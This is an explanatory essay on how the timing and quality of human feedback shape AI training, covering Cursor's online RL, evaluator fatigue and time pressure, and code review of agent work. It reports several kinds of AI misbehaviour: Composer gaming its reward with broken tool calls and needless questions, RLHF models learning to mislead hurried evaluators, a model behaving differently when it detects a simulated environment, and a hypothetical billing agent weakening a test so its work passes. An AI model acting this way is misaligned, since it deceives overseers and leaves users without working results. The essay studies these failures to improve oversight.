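At Airbnb, support staff labelled an AI system's suggested replies while helping customers. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-in-the-Loop*, report that this shortened the time between model updates from three months to weeks. They also compared labelling during the conversation with labelling after it, using about 2,000 cases. For three of the four kinds of label, including which reply was better, timing made almost no difference to how well the labels agreed with what reviewers saw in the conversation. For the fourth, which identified information the system should have had but lacked, agreement was 76.5% for immediate labels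 and 63.9% for delayed ones. Perhaps staff had forgotten some of what they looked up.

Cursor's editor collects feedback without asking for it. Its Tab model suggests the programmer's next change, and the programmer accepts it by pressing a key or carries on typing. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing a suggestion earns on average

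0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%.

Cursor trains Tab with a policy gradient, which averages R · ∇ log π(action) over the actions taken, where R is the reward. This average gives the right direction for improvement only if the actions come from the policy being trained. After each update, the existing data come from the previous policy, so Cursor releases the new version to users and collects more. One cycle took 1.5 to 2 hours, and Tab handled over 400 million requests a day.

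The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. They therefore accepted about as many suggestions per request as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The main benefit was that they saw fewer unwanted suggestions.

### A new Composer every five hours

In March 2026, Jackson and colleagues at Cursor described a similar process for Composer, the company's coding agent. Cursor releases a version to users, collects billions of tokens of their interactions and turns their responses into rewards. It then updates the model, tests it for any serious decline and releases the new version if the results are good. The cycle takes about five hours, so nearly all the training data come from the current version.

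Cursor wanted real users involved in training because they are difficult to simulate. Its usual training runs the agent in simulated copies of a programmer's computer. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's Federico Cassano says that the model can sometimes tell these copies from real computers and behaves differently in them. To speed up this simulated training, Cursor updates the model's weights while practice sessions are still running. The model may therefore change before a session ends, which makes that session's data slightly stale. Waiting for every session to finish would leave about half of the computing capacity idle.

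Cursor tested the real-time method on Composer 1.5 by giving different users different versions:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The agent's edit stays in the code | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

The gains in the first two measures are modest, and Cursor did not publish the number of users or the margin of error. The model has also changed since then. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* describes Composer 2.5, which succeeded Composer 2 and also learned from hints inserted where it made a mistake.

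### Two ways to avoid a bad score

During real-time training, Composer learned two habits that spared it negative rewards without helping users. Both exploited gaps in what the reward covered.

One was making broken tool calls, which Cursor at first discarded from the training data, as described earlier. Suppose that on a difficult task the model makes a proper attempt 90% of the time and a broken call 10% of the time. Most proper attempts fail and receive a negative reward, which makes proper attempts less likely. Broken calls receive no penalty, so their share grows, since the probabilities must add up to 1. Cursor fixed this by keeping broken calls in the data as negative examples.

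The other habit was to ask a clarifying question instead of making a risky edit. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it could not be penalized for code it didn't write. Cursor wants Tab to show nothing when a suggestion would probably be wrong, whereas a coding agent that keeps asking questions leaves the work undone. Some questions are useful, but nothing in the reward discouraged Composer from asking too many. The share of responses with edits would have fallen sharply if Cursor's staff had not noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward.

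Cursor does not report how long either habit lasted before anyone noticed it. The five-hour cycle determines how soon a corrected reward can produce a better model, but someone has to discover the fault first. Until then, a short cycle reinforces the bad habit several times a day.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in real-time training because real users complain when their work isn't done, whereas a model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score. This is a good argument when users notice the fault. Someone who wanted an edit and got a fifth question will probably object, but the user of the billing agent sees that all tests pass and has no reason to complain.

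### Learning from corrections without retraining

An agent can also use feedback while its weights stay fixed. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) gave agents a memory of written rules that they could search in later tasks. After each task, the agent received feedback and wrote a rule of the form "when this happens, do that". The system blocked new rules during a task so a confident mistake could not enter the memory before feedback arrived.

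They tested this on 97 simulated banking tasks in July 2026. Another model played the customer, and the agent succeeded if the bank's records ended up exactly right. Each agent attempted every task four times, finishing one round of all 97 before starting the next. All the agents could search about 700 policy documents. One group learned only whether it had succeeded. Another also received the correct sequence of actions after each failure. These are the results for Mistral Large, a model with openly available weights:

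| Feedback after each task | Successful attempts | Tasks solved at least once | Solved again on the next attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None kept | 6.4% | 13 | – |
| Success or failure | 10.3% | 16 | 88% |
| Success or failure, plus a correction | 17.0% | 32 | 65% |

Corrections helped the agent solve many more tasks, though less dependably. The difference appeared only after the first round, once the memory was no longer empty. Claude Sonnet 5, a stronger model, improved from 24.8% to 39.7% with corrections. Each model also did better when it used the rules the other had written, so the rules didn't help only the model that wrote them.

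The tests suited the method because the same tasks came back four times and the feedback was always correct. Each condition ran only once, and the researchers work for the company that makes the memory system. The results show that an agent can reuse a correction when a situation recurs, but not that it learns to handle new kinds of task.

These corrections stay usable for longer than the training data for Tab. A policy gradient needs actions from the current model, but a rule about when to refund a fee stays valid for any model until the bank changes its policy. Even a correction that arrives weeks later can go straight into the memory.

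### What a short cycle leaves out

Composer usually receives a user's reaction within an hour of suggesting an edit, so a model updated every five hours can learn from whether the user accepts the change, undoes it or complains at once. If the billing agent's faulty repair leads to customer complaints a month later, Cursor could have released up to 144 new versions by then. Each would have been trained on the reactions of users who were satisfied with repairs that looked finished, just as chatbot users can be satisfied with advice they later regret.

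If developers waited for the complaints, they could judge the policy's behaviour with better information, but training would have changed the policy by then. The label could still help to train a reward model, since Wolf and colleagues found that old labels remain useful, but it would not reveal any tricks the policy had learned in the meantime. Developers who want feedback on the current policy that also accounts for consequences have to predict those consequences, for example with a simulation, or use slower evidence as a separate check on the fast cycle.

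Longer tasks will slow feedback in any case. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work in the background for hours before a user responds. They think this feedback will be less frequent but clearer, because the user will judge a complete result instead of a single edit. The feedback would still come before most of the result's consequences, and the user would have to check far more work.

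## Time pressure and fatigue: when the evaluator's condition enters the label

When an agent does more work before anyone judges it, the evaluator has more to check at once. Someone with five minutes to review an hour's work will skip parts of it, and someone on the eightieth log of the day may skip more. Time pressure and fatigue can each change the label, but the training data usually record only the evaluator's choice.

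### How hurrying changes a choice

Psychologists often use the drift-diffusion model to describe a choice between two options. In this model, a person collects noisy evidence bit by bit, and on average it points towards the better option. The person decides when the running total reaches a boundary, which is +a for one option and −a for the other. The drift rate v is the average speed at which evidence builds up, so it is higher when one option is clearly better. The boundary a is the amount of evidence the person wants before deciding, and a deadline usually lowers it.

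*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024), which combines choices with their speed to learn what people want, gives the standard formulas:

chance of choosing the better option = 1 / (1 + e^(−2av))

average decision time = (a / v) · tanh(av)

The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as av grows. The unit of time is arbitrary. Suppose two evaluators compare the same answers with v = 1, and one is cautious while the other is in a hurry:

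| | Cautious (a = 1.5) | Rushed (a = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses the better answer | 95% | 73% |
| Average decision time | 1.36 | 0.23 |

Taking a majority vote of rushed labels requires more total evaluator time than using cautious labels to reach the same reliability, even though the rushed evaluator is about 5.9 times faster. In a large vote, each additional label multiplies the chance of a wrong majority by roughly 1/cosh(av), which is 0.43 for a cautious label and 0.89 for a rushed one. About 7 rushed labels (the ratio of ln cosh(1.5) to ln cosh(0.5)) are therefore needed to reduce the error as much as one cautious label, which takes about a fifth more time. The disadvantage is larger in small votes, where matching a single cautious label takes 11 rushed ones.

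Reading time makes rushed labels even less efficient. If everyone needs one unit of time to read the answers before weighing them, a cautious label takes 2.36 units and a rushed one 1.23. The rushed evaluator is then less than twice as fast, and a large vote of rushed labels takes about 3.7 times as long as an equally reliable vote of cautious ones.

Hurrying also shrinks the score differences that a reward model learns. The choice formula is the Bradley-Terry model with a score difference of 2av, so the same two answers are scored 3 points apart if the evaluators are cautious and 1 point apart if they are rushed. The better answer still scores higher. But if evaluators take care over short answers and rush through long ones, the reward model will treat large differences between long answers as small ones.

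Extra time helps only if there is evidence to find. When v is 0, the evaluator is right half the time, however long they take. For example, if an evaluator can't see the step where the billing agent weakened its test, studying the final summary for another hour won't help.

### Errors that a vote cannot correct

More labels help if the errors are random. An evaluator who loses their place or presses the wrong key is as likely to favour one answer as the other, so these errors roughly cancel out over many labels.

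When many evaluators share a shortcut, their errors don't cancel out when their labels are combined. Suppose people in a hurry treat length as a sign of quality, and 60% of them prefer a long, wrong answer to a short, correct one. The majority of 101 labels will then favour the wrong answer about 98% of the time. In the drift-diffusion model, the shortcut makes the drift rate v negative, so evidence builds up towards the wrong answer. A reward model fitted to these labels scores the long answer about 0.4 points higher than the short one, and training then teaches the policy to write longer answers.

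The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that common errors in preference data include a preference for longer answers, a preference for fluent but wrong answers, and labels that change over time. It suggests controlling for length, checking facts, and giving annotators regular calibration tasks to detect drift.

Carelessness can also push labels in one direction. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many annotators have no settled opinion on what they are asked, especially about values, and make up a preference on the spot. They found that inconsistent answers in two datasets of human ratings leaned in particular directions. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts and shifted average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. The removed annotators may also have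 held different views from the rest, so carelessness may not explain all of these changes.

### Evaluators with three minutes

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF teaches models to exploit the weaknesses of hurried evaluators. They trained two small models, one to answer questions about long stories and the other to write programs. The first model had to choose between two answers and argue for its choice.

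The researchers trained the question-answering model twice, once with a reward model that had learned from human judgements of similar arguments and once with a reward model that had learned from general chatbot preferences. For programming, they used a substitute for human judgement that rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem. They chose this because a pilot study had shown that evaluators mostly ran a few simple tests.

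People then judged the models' work from before and after RLHF. The 35 people who judged answers had three minutes for each one. They could consult the story, but at an average of about 5,000 tokens it would take roughly a quarter of an hour to read. Ten students had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests. The table shows how their judgements changed:

| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programming |
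|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' actual accuracy hardly improved. The last row covers only tasks that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise isn't due to a change in which tasks it failed.

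The evaluators put in at least as much effort after RLHF as before. They used the full three minutes for both versions of the question-answering model, and spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF (558 seconds versus 540). But after RLHF, the question-answering model's arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more believable. The programs were harder to read, so the students relied more on their own tests, and some wrong programs passed all of a student's tests.

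The experiment's time limits applied only to the people who judged the finished models. Evaluators with no time limit made the human judgements behind the task-specific reward, so the experiment doesn't test time pressure in training, though it is sometimes taken as evidence about it. Wen and colleagues also had no comparison group that judged the same outputs with unlimited time, so the results don't show how many of the errors the deadline caused.

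A later re-examination weakened the main claim. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, released in December 2025, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll describe two serious problems they found in the code. During training, the software cut the stories so short that about 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question, so the policy couldn't learn to answer correctly. The reward model did not see the story at all, so it could not distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

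They repeated the training with the general reward model, but gave the full story to both the reward model and the policy, switched to a newer language model, and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed around 50% in the original experiment. When they kept the newer model but again hid the story from the reward model and shortened it for the policy, accuracy barely improved. But the original pattern, in which the reward model's score rose while accuracy fell, did not recur, so it also depended on the older model or its prompts.

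The re-examination covers one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. In the programming setting, the software cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. These limits may have encouraged dense code, but nobody reran the programming setting without them.

Wen and colleagues responded that they left the information out intentionally, because real evaluators have limited time and can't check a long text either. In the drift-diffusion model, this makes v close to 0 for correctness, so evaluators can judge only how persuasive the argument is. The experiment is reasonable evidence of what a policy learns from an evaluator who can't check anything, but much weaker evidence about ordinary RLHF, where evaluators can usually check part of an answer.

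*Machine Bullshit* (2025) also found that RLHF made answers more popular and more misleading. After training, more than 80% of answers received the top rating. In a simulated marketplace, the model made more unverified claims and used more empty rhetoric, vague wording and misleading but technically true statements. This supports the general concern, but the experiment did not vary how much time evaluators had.

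### What a fast answer reveals

An evaluator's speed can also be useful information, because people tend to decide quickly when they have a strong preference. Researchers can use the drift-diffusion model to estimate the strength of a preference from the time taken to decide.

This is most helpful when nearly everyone makes the same choice. Suppose a = 1, one pair of answers has v = 2, and another has v = 4. Evaluators choose the better answer 98.2% of the time for the first pair and almost always for the second, so it takes a great many labels to tell the two cases apart. But the average decision time falls from 0.48 to 0.25, which is much easier to detect. If a choice counts as +1 for one option and −1 for the other, the two formulas combine into a simple rule:

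v / a = average choice / average decision time.

*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* used this rule in simulations built on three datasets of real human choices. The software misidentified the person's favourite option less often when it used response times as well as choices. Response times helped most when preferences were strong and added little when preferences were weak.

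Response times can also help when evaluators disagree. Suppose 70% of them slightly prefer answer A (v = 0.5) and 30% strongly prefer answer B (v = −2), again with a = 1. A wins about 52% of the labels, although the average preference, 0.7 × 0.5 − 0.3 × 2 = −0.25, favours B. The 30% who prefer B also decide about twice as fast as the others, which shows that their preference is stronger. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that software can recover the average preference from choices and times, even if each person is anonymous and supplies only one label. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) makes a similar argument for using response times to adapt a reward model to new kinds of people, and shows that choices alone are not always enough.

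Time pressure undermines these methods. Echenique and colleagues assume that everyone uses the same boundary, but a deadline lowers it. In the earlier example, v / a is 0.67 for the cautious evaluator and 2 for the rushed one. If the software uses the same boundary for both, the rushed evaluator's preference seems three times as strong, although v is 1 for both. If it uses only their choices, the rushed evaluator's preference seems a third as strong. Response times therefore don't remove the effect of hurrying unless the software also has a record of who was in a hurry.

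Another difficulty is that the formulas describe only the time spent deciding, so the software has to subtract the time spent reading. That may be nearly constant for pictures, but Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, note that it can depend on the text in language tasks. Their method limits the effect of errors in the estimated times, and it did better than learning from choices alone in tests on image preferences.

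Most datasets for training language models do not record response times, but MultiPref, which has labels from 227 crowdworkers, does. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) used it to test a more cautious method, which assumes only that faster answers tend to show stronger preferences when the same person judges texts of similar length. The method ranks such comparisons by speed and trains the reward model to give larger score differences to the faster ones.

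In simulations, this method matched ordinary training with only 61–83% of the data. On MultiPref, response time was not a useful sign of preference strength. The crowdworkers also had to explain their choices and answer other questions, which may have hidden how long they spent deciding. Agreement among the four people who judged each pair was a better guide, and using it improved the reward model's score on a separate test by 3 percentage points. Comparing each person only with themselves corrects for people who are always fast, but not for someone who speeds up because they are tired.

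### Labels that change as the work goes on

Fatigue is harder to study than a deadline because researchers can set a deadline but can only infer how tired someone is. Timestamps on the labels can provide some clues.

In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), three students labelled 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language, mainly as positive, negative or neutral. After a short training phase, they worked through seven batches of 500. Their agreement fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last, on a scale where 0 is what random labelling would produce and 1 is perfect agreement.

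The researchers looked for signs that the students had started labeling without much thought. The average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4–1.5 during training to 1.7–1.9 in the last two batches, and the increase was clear for two of the three students. The change is small, however, since runs would have averaged about 1.6 if the tweets had appeared in random order with the dataset's overall mix of labels. A late batch with more neutral tweets would also produce longer runs, even from a fully attentive student.

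Working faster did not explain the students' disagreement. The typical time per tweet fell from about 20 seconds to less than 9, but most of the drop came early, while agreement was still high. Agreement fell most sharply between the fourth and fifth batches, after the students' speed had levelled off. They probably sped up early on because of practice, which can make decisions faster without making them careless.

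The best predictor was how far apart in time the students had labelled the same tweet:

| Time between first and last label | Tweets | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1 minute to 1 hour | 120 | 0.80 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| Over 1 day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

This might mean that people's standards drift between sessions, as they did within minutes for the video game raters in Ji and Chen's study. But the gaps were also longest in the later batches, when the students had deadlines and tests. Fatigue, competing work and drifting standards all increased together, and three people are too few to separate their effects. Students who labelled a tweet within the same minute may also have been working side by side. Abdulmumin and colleagues recommend that annotators finish each batch within a set period, which should help whichever explanation is right.

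A larger experiment found a decline within half an hour. Shahriari, Hashky and colleagues, in *Comparison of Text-Based Inputs for Human-in-the-Loop Feedback in Vision–Language Models*, analysed feedback from 136 people who checked AI-written descriptions of short videos. Each person had 30 minutes to check up to 100 clips. One group answered only yes or no, another marked incorrect words, a third corrected them, and a fourth wrote free text.

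Participants became much faster after the first 25 clips with no clear loss of quality. Quality fell mainly in the last 25 clips. The drop was especially large for free text, which had given the best feedback until then but ended up worse than marking or correcting words. A form of feedback that looks best in a short trial may therefore be a poor choice for a full day's work. The decline could come from boredom or fatigue, but participants were also close to the 30-minute limit by then, so some may have been trying to finish.

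The same team trained models on the feedback and compared the four types. Free text and word-level corrections produced the most accurate models. The team did not train one model on early feedback and another on late feedback, which would have shown whether the decline affected learning.

Some researchers want to assign labeling work according to how tired people are. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) tests a system that considers mood and fatigue when choosing who should label the next item. Its annotators are simulated, and their fatigue rises whenever they pass a preset number of labels. The tests can show whether the system responds sensibly to this kind of fatigue, but not whether real annotators tire that way.

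### Older research on attention and tired decisions

Psychologists have studied fading attention since the 1940s, when Norman Mackworth investigated why radar operators missed signals. He had people watch a pointer move around a blank dial in equal steps and report the rare jumps of double length. They missed noticeably more of these jumps after the first half hour of a two-hour watch. Researchers have since found this decline, called the vigilance decrement, in many tasks that involve waiting for a rare event.

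Watching a mostly reliable agent is a task of this kind. Only one of the billing agent's 30 steps is seriously wrong, and most runs may have no errors to catch. A supervisor can start to miss bad steps for two reasons. Their perception may get worse, so that they mistake bad steps for good ones and good steps for bad ones. Or they may become less willing to object when they are unsure, because nearly every earlier step was fine. In the second case, mistaken approvals will be more common than mistaken objections. If the training software also treats silence as approval, even a supervisor who has stopped paying attention supplies positive labels.

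The evidence for decision fatigue, the idea that making many decisions wears out a person's judgement, is more disputed. The best-known example comes from Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011), who analysed more than 1,000 rulings by Israeli parole judges. The share of favourable rulings fell from about 65% at the start of a session to nearly zero at the end, then returned to about 65% after a meal break.

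Critics pointed out that the order of the cases wasn't random. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard found that prisoners without a lawyer, who were less likely to win, usually came last before a break. Favourable rulings took longer, and Glöckner used simulations to show that part of the pattern could therefore arise if judges avoided starting a long case just before a break. In 2016, Hagger and colleagues coordinated a replication in 23 laboratories to test the related theory that self-control draws on a limited supply, and found an effect close to zero.

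The same problem can affect preference labels. If annotators leave difficult comparisons until the end of the day, their late labels will look worse even if they aren't tired. Randomizing the order of the comparisons rules out this explanation, and having each annotator repeat some comparisons at different times shows whether their choices change.

### From a tired evaluator to a trained model

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, set out how an evaluator's condition could reach the finished model. They present this as a hypothesis, together with a plan for testing it. Suppose evaluators in a normal state prefer answer A to answer B with probability p, and strain changes this by δ. If a fraction f of the labels come from strained evaluators, the reward model learns from an average preference of

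p + fδ.

If p is 50%, f is 20% and δ is 15 percentage points, the average becomes 53%. The reward model then scores A about 0.12 points above B, although rested evaluators would have rated them equal. Collecting more labels under the same conditions only makes the 53% estimate more precise.

Training can enlarge this difference. Under the optimal policy for the standard RLHF objective, a score difference of Δr multiplies the odds of writing A instead of B by e^(Δr/λ), where λ sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original policy. The odds rise by 13% when λ = 1 and more than triple when λ = 0.1.

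Evaluators who work under the same conditions can also make a dataset less informative than its size suggests. In one of Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's examples, 1,000 evaluators work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between members of a group. Their labels are then about as informative as those of 48 independent people. The correlation doesn't change the average bias, but makes it harder to measure. Its value is an assumption, because nobody has measured it among RLHF evaluators.

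If this hypothesis is right, evaluators under prolonged strain should prefer answers that offer immediate sympathy and strong validation and put off practical advice. Models trained on their labels should then show this style mostly in response to prompts about distress or loneliness. If the models are equally warm on every topic, a general preference for friendly answers better explains the result. The preference data should also show an evaluator's choices shifting during a session and as they see more disturbing material. The hypothesis is weaker if those choices stay stable after controlling for topic, model version and changes in the instructions.

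Most of the evidence for strain comes from people who moderate violent or abusive content, and little from people who compare chatbot answers. A sympathetic style could also come from a company's deliberate choices, so tests of finished models can't establish the cause. Testing the most direct prediction, that evaluators increasingly favour answers that validate the user as their exposure grows, requires records that only the companies and their contractors have.

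Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that the size of any such effect in real RLHF is still unknown. The tweet and video studies both trained models on the labels they collected, but neither compared models trained on early labels with models trained on late ones. To test how fatigue in preference labelling affects a trained model, researchers would have to give evaluators the same pairs of answers at the beginning and end of a shift, in random order and with the same deadline. They could then train one policy on each set of labels and have rested evaluators compare the results. If tired evaluators make only random errors, adding more of their labels should close most of the gap between the two policies. If they share a shortcut, the gap will remain, and the policy trained on end-of-shift labels will have learned to exploit that shortcut.

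## Code review: watching the agent work or reading the finished change

Programmers can give a coding agent live feedback by watching it edit files and run commands, and approving or refusing individual actions. Or they can review its work retrospectively by letting it finish and reading a pull request, a proposed set of changes that a project's maintainers either merge into the main code or close.

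The timing of the review also changes what the person sees. Someone who watches the billing agent sees several failed repairs and then, at step 9, the edit that weakens the test. A pull request mainly shows how the files changed, so its reader sees a few changed lines in a test but not the failures that led to them. An action that changed no project files, such as copying customer records to another server, would not appear in the pull request.

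### When a decision reaches training

Many of these decisions protect only the codebase, since closing a pull request, like refusing a command, changes the agent's policy only if someone trains on the decision. Cursor trains on accepted suggestions and on edits that stay in the code. A developer could use pull requests the same way, with a reward of 1 for a merge and 0 for a closure. The decisions differ in how much of the work such a reward would cover:

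| Decision | What it can protect | What training on it would reward or penalise |
|---|---|---|
| A user refuses a command | Whatever the command would have changed | One action |
| A user accepts an edit | The user's files, if they read the edit first | One edit |
| A maintainer merges or closes a pull request | The main code | The whole run, including steps the reviewer never saw |
| A maintainer later undoes a merged change | Customers from then on | The whole run, if someone traces the fault back to it |

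Merged code can also influence a later model without any reward. Language models learn to program partly from public code, so a faulty change in a public project may become an example for them to imitate.

### How much a reviewer can read

The best-known figures on reviewing speed come from SmartBear, a company that sells code review software, which studied reviews at the network equipment maker Cisco. CM Crossroads' *largest case study code reviews ever* recommends that reviewers read about 200 lines at a time and never more than 400, go no faster than 400 to 500 lines an hour, and stop before the hour is up. Someone who gets through more than 1,000 lines an hour is probably not looking at the code at all. At 400 lines an hour, a 2,000-line change from an agent would take five hours, spread over at least five sittings.

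These limits are rules of thumb. SmartBear measured how many defects reviewers reported per line, but nobody knows how many defects the code actually contained. Long changes may contain more routine code with fewer defects, which would also lower the number reported per line. The company also had a commercial interest in code review.

In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) tested whether reviewers read the end of a change as carefully as the beginning. Review tools usually list files in alphabetical order. In 219,476 pull requests from 138 Java projects, files further down the list received fewer comments, even after the researchers accounted for the size of each change. They then asked 106 people to review a change to five short files without telling them that it contained two defects. One defect was in the first file and the other in the last, and about half of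 the participants saw the change with these two files swapped.

| Defect | Found when its file came first | Found when its file came last |
|---|---|---|
| A condition that left out one case | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| A missing "break" instruction | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

The odds of finding the left-out case were 64% lower when its file came last. They fell from 34/22 to 18/32, where the first number is the people who found the defect and the second is those who didn't. The difference for the missing instruction was not statistically significant. Participants had the first file on screen for 8.6 minutes on average and the last for 6.1. Most didn't think a defect's position had affected whether they found it.

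A file's position in a pull request probably affects reviewers' attention more than the software's final quality. In *Does Order Matter?*, Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) examined 330,343 pull requests and checked which files later needed bug fixes. The share needing fixes rose only from 56.7% for files in first position to 61.5% for files in thirtieth. The pull request's size had a clearer effect on attention. Each additional file reduced the odds that any given file would receive a comment by about 8.7%, so ten more files would cut them by about 60%. Files that did receive comments were no less likely to need a fix later. This doesn't prove that comments are useless, because reviewers may comment most on the files that are hardest to get right.

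The billing agent's weakened test is in a place where reviewers may miss it. Test files often come late in alphabetical order, and in Fregnan and colleagues' data they also received fewer comments than other files in similar positions.

### Pair programming against later review

Long before coding agents existed, programmers compared checking code as it was written with checking it afterwards. In pair programming, two people work at one computer, so one can check the code while the other writes it. *Two controlled experiments concerning the comparison of pair programming to peer review* (Müller, 2005) compared this with review after the code was written. In the experiments, 38 computer science students each did one of two small tasks in a pair and the other alone. Those working alone wrote a program without running it, had another student check it against a list of common errors, and then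 tested it. To make the effort comparable, everyone had to keep working until their program passed at least 95 of 100 tests.

| | Pairs | Single programmers with review |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness before the required tests | 54.8% | 42.4% |
| Correctness at the end | 96.7% | 97.3% |
| Total working time, counting both people | 547 minutes | 512 minutes |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Even combined, Müller's two experiments had only about a 70% chance of detecting a large difference in cost and a 34% chance of detecting a medium one. A very large advantage for either method is therefore unlikely, but the experiments could easily have missed a smaller one. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) also concludes that the two methods cost about the same, except when pairs write their tests before their code. In that case, later review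 was cheaper, and one experiment found a 28% saving for programs of similar quality.

Pair programming is only a rough guide to watching an agent. A human partner types slowly enough to follow, explains what they are doing and can swap roles. An agent can change a dozen files in the time a person takes to read one, and its user may write none of the code.

### Defects that pass the checks

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied how people check an agent's code. It began with interviews of 12 regular users of generative AI, which suggest that live oversight can become a formality. Participants described approving commands without reading them and looking away while an agent worked, and one watched YouTube. Some did this deliberately because the task was unimportant, while others didn't notice they were doing it until something went wrong.

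In the main experiment, 36 people who knew Python completed six short tasks with a coding agent. Two of the agent's programs were correct, two failed the automatic checks, with a comment explaining the problem, and two contained a silent defect, which the checks did not detect. Participants could read and edit the code, run it with their own inputs and question the agent. The researchers had told them the checks covered only basic functions.

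Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a usable result (39%). In 34 of the 43 misses (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect. A developer who collected these approvals as labels could not remove the mistaken ones by asking evaluators how confident they were.

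Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair itself, so this doesn't show that another five minutes would have saved the others. What people checked also mattered. The researchers traced how far each attempt got:

| Stage reached | Silent defects |
|---|---|
| Participant did more than run the required checks | 65 of 71 |
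| Checked something specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more by reading and editing the code directly. In one task, the agent's program was supposed to calculate a customer's balance but ignored refunds. A test with a charge and an equal refund would reveal this, because the balance should be zero, but rerunning the supplied example or making a vague request to "check the code" would not. Participants fixed 75% of the silent defects in this task but only 8% in the hardest one, so the overall figure of 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose.

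Programming experience helped. Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, although these groups had only six and seven people, respectively. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

After the first three tasks, participants learned how well their solutions had really worked. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. They did extra checks about as often as before, but more of those checks exposed the defect, and participants were better at recognising it. Seeing the results may have taught them what to look for, though practice and the suspicion that the tasks contained traps could also explain the improvement.

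A visible failure seemed to make people more careful for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came directly after a task with failed checks, but only 1 of 11 (9.1%) when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from just six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive, though it remained statistically significant after they adjusted for task difficulty. If the effect is real, it is a problem for anyone reviewing a good agent, because most of the agent's failures will come after a long run of correct work.

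Participants in the experiment checked each edit after the agent had made it, in the same session, so the setup resembles neither constant watching nor a formal pull request. At least one participant found the stakes too low to put in much effort. The experiment shows how people can approve faulty code after real attempts to check it, but not whether they would have done better by watching the agent write it.

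### Twice as many pull requests

A company that adopts coding agents has to review more code, usually without a matching increase in reviewers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI. In its main estimate, the paper attributes a 1.46-fold increase to AI use, and the rest may reflect other changes at the company.

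The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold because the company also had more active developers. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each had about twice as many to handle. Reviewing changed as a result:

| Share of pull requests with | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | About 50% | About 50% |
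| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical pull request grew from 35 to 61 changed lines, still far below SmartBear's limit of 200. Reviewers were short of time because of the number of pull requests, not their length. The typical reviewer gave twice as many approvals without comments as before and no more written reviews, though an approval without a comment could still follow a careful reading.

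Human review has also declined in some open-source AI projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined repositories from 224 organisations. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests without signs of AI use. The share was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for pull requests with such signs, but weighting the results by contributor removed this gap. For heavily automated contributors ("fleet operators" in the study), the share reviewed fell below 30%. The comparable figure for this group was only about 50% in early 2024, before agents were in use, so automation does not explain the whole difference.

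### What reverts can and cannot reveal

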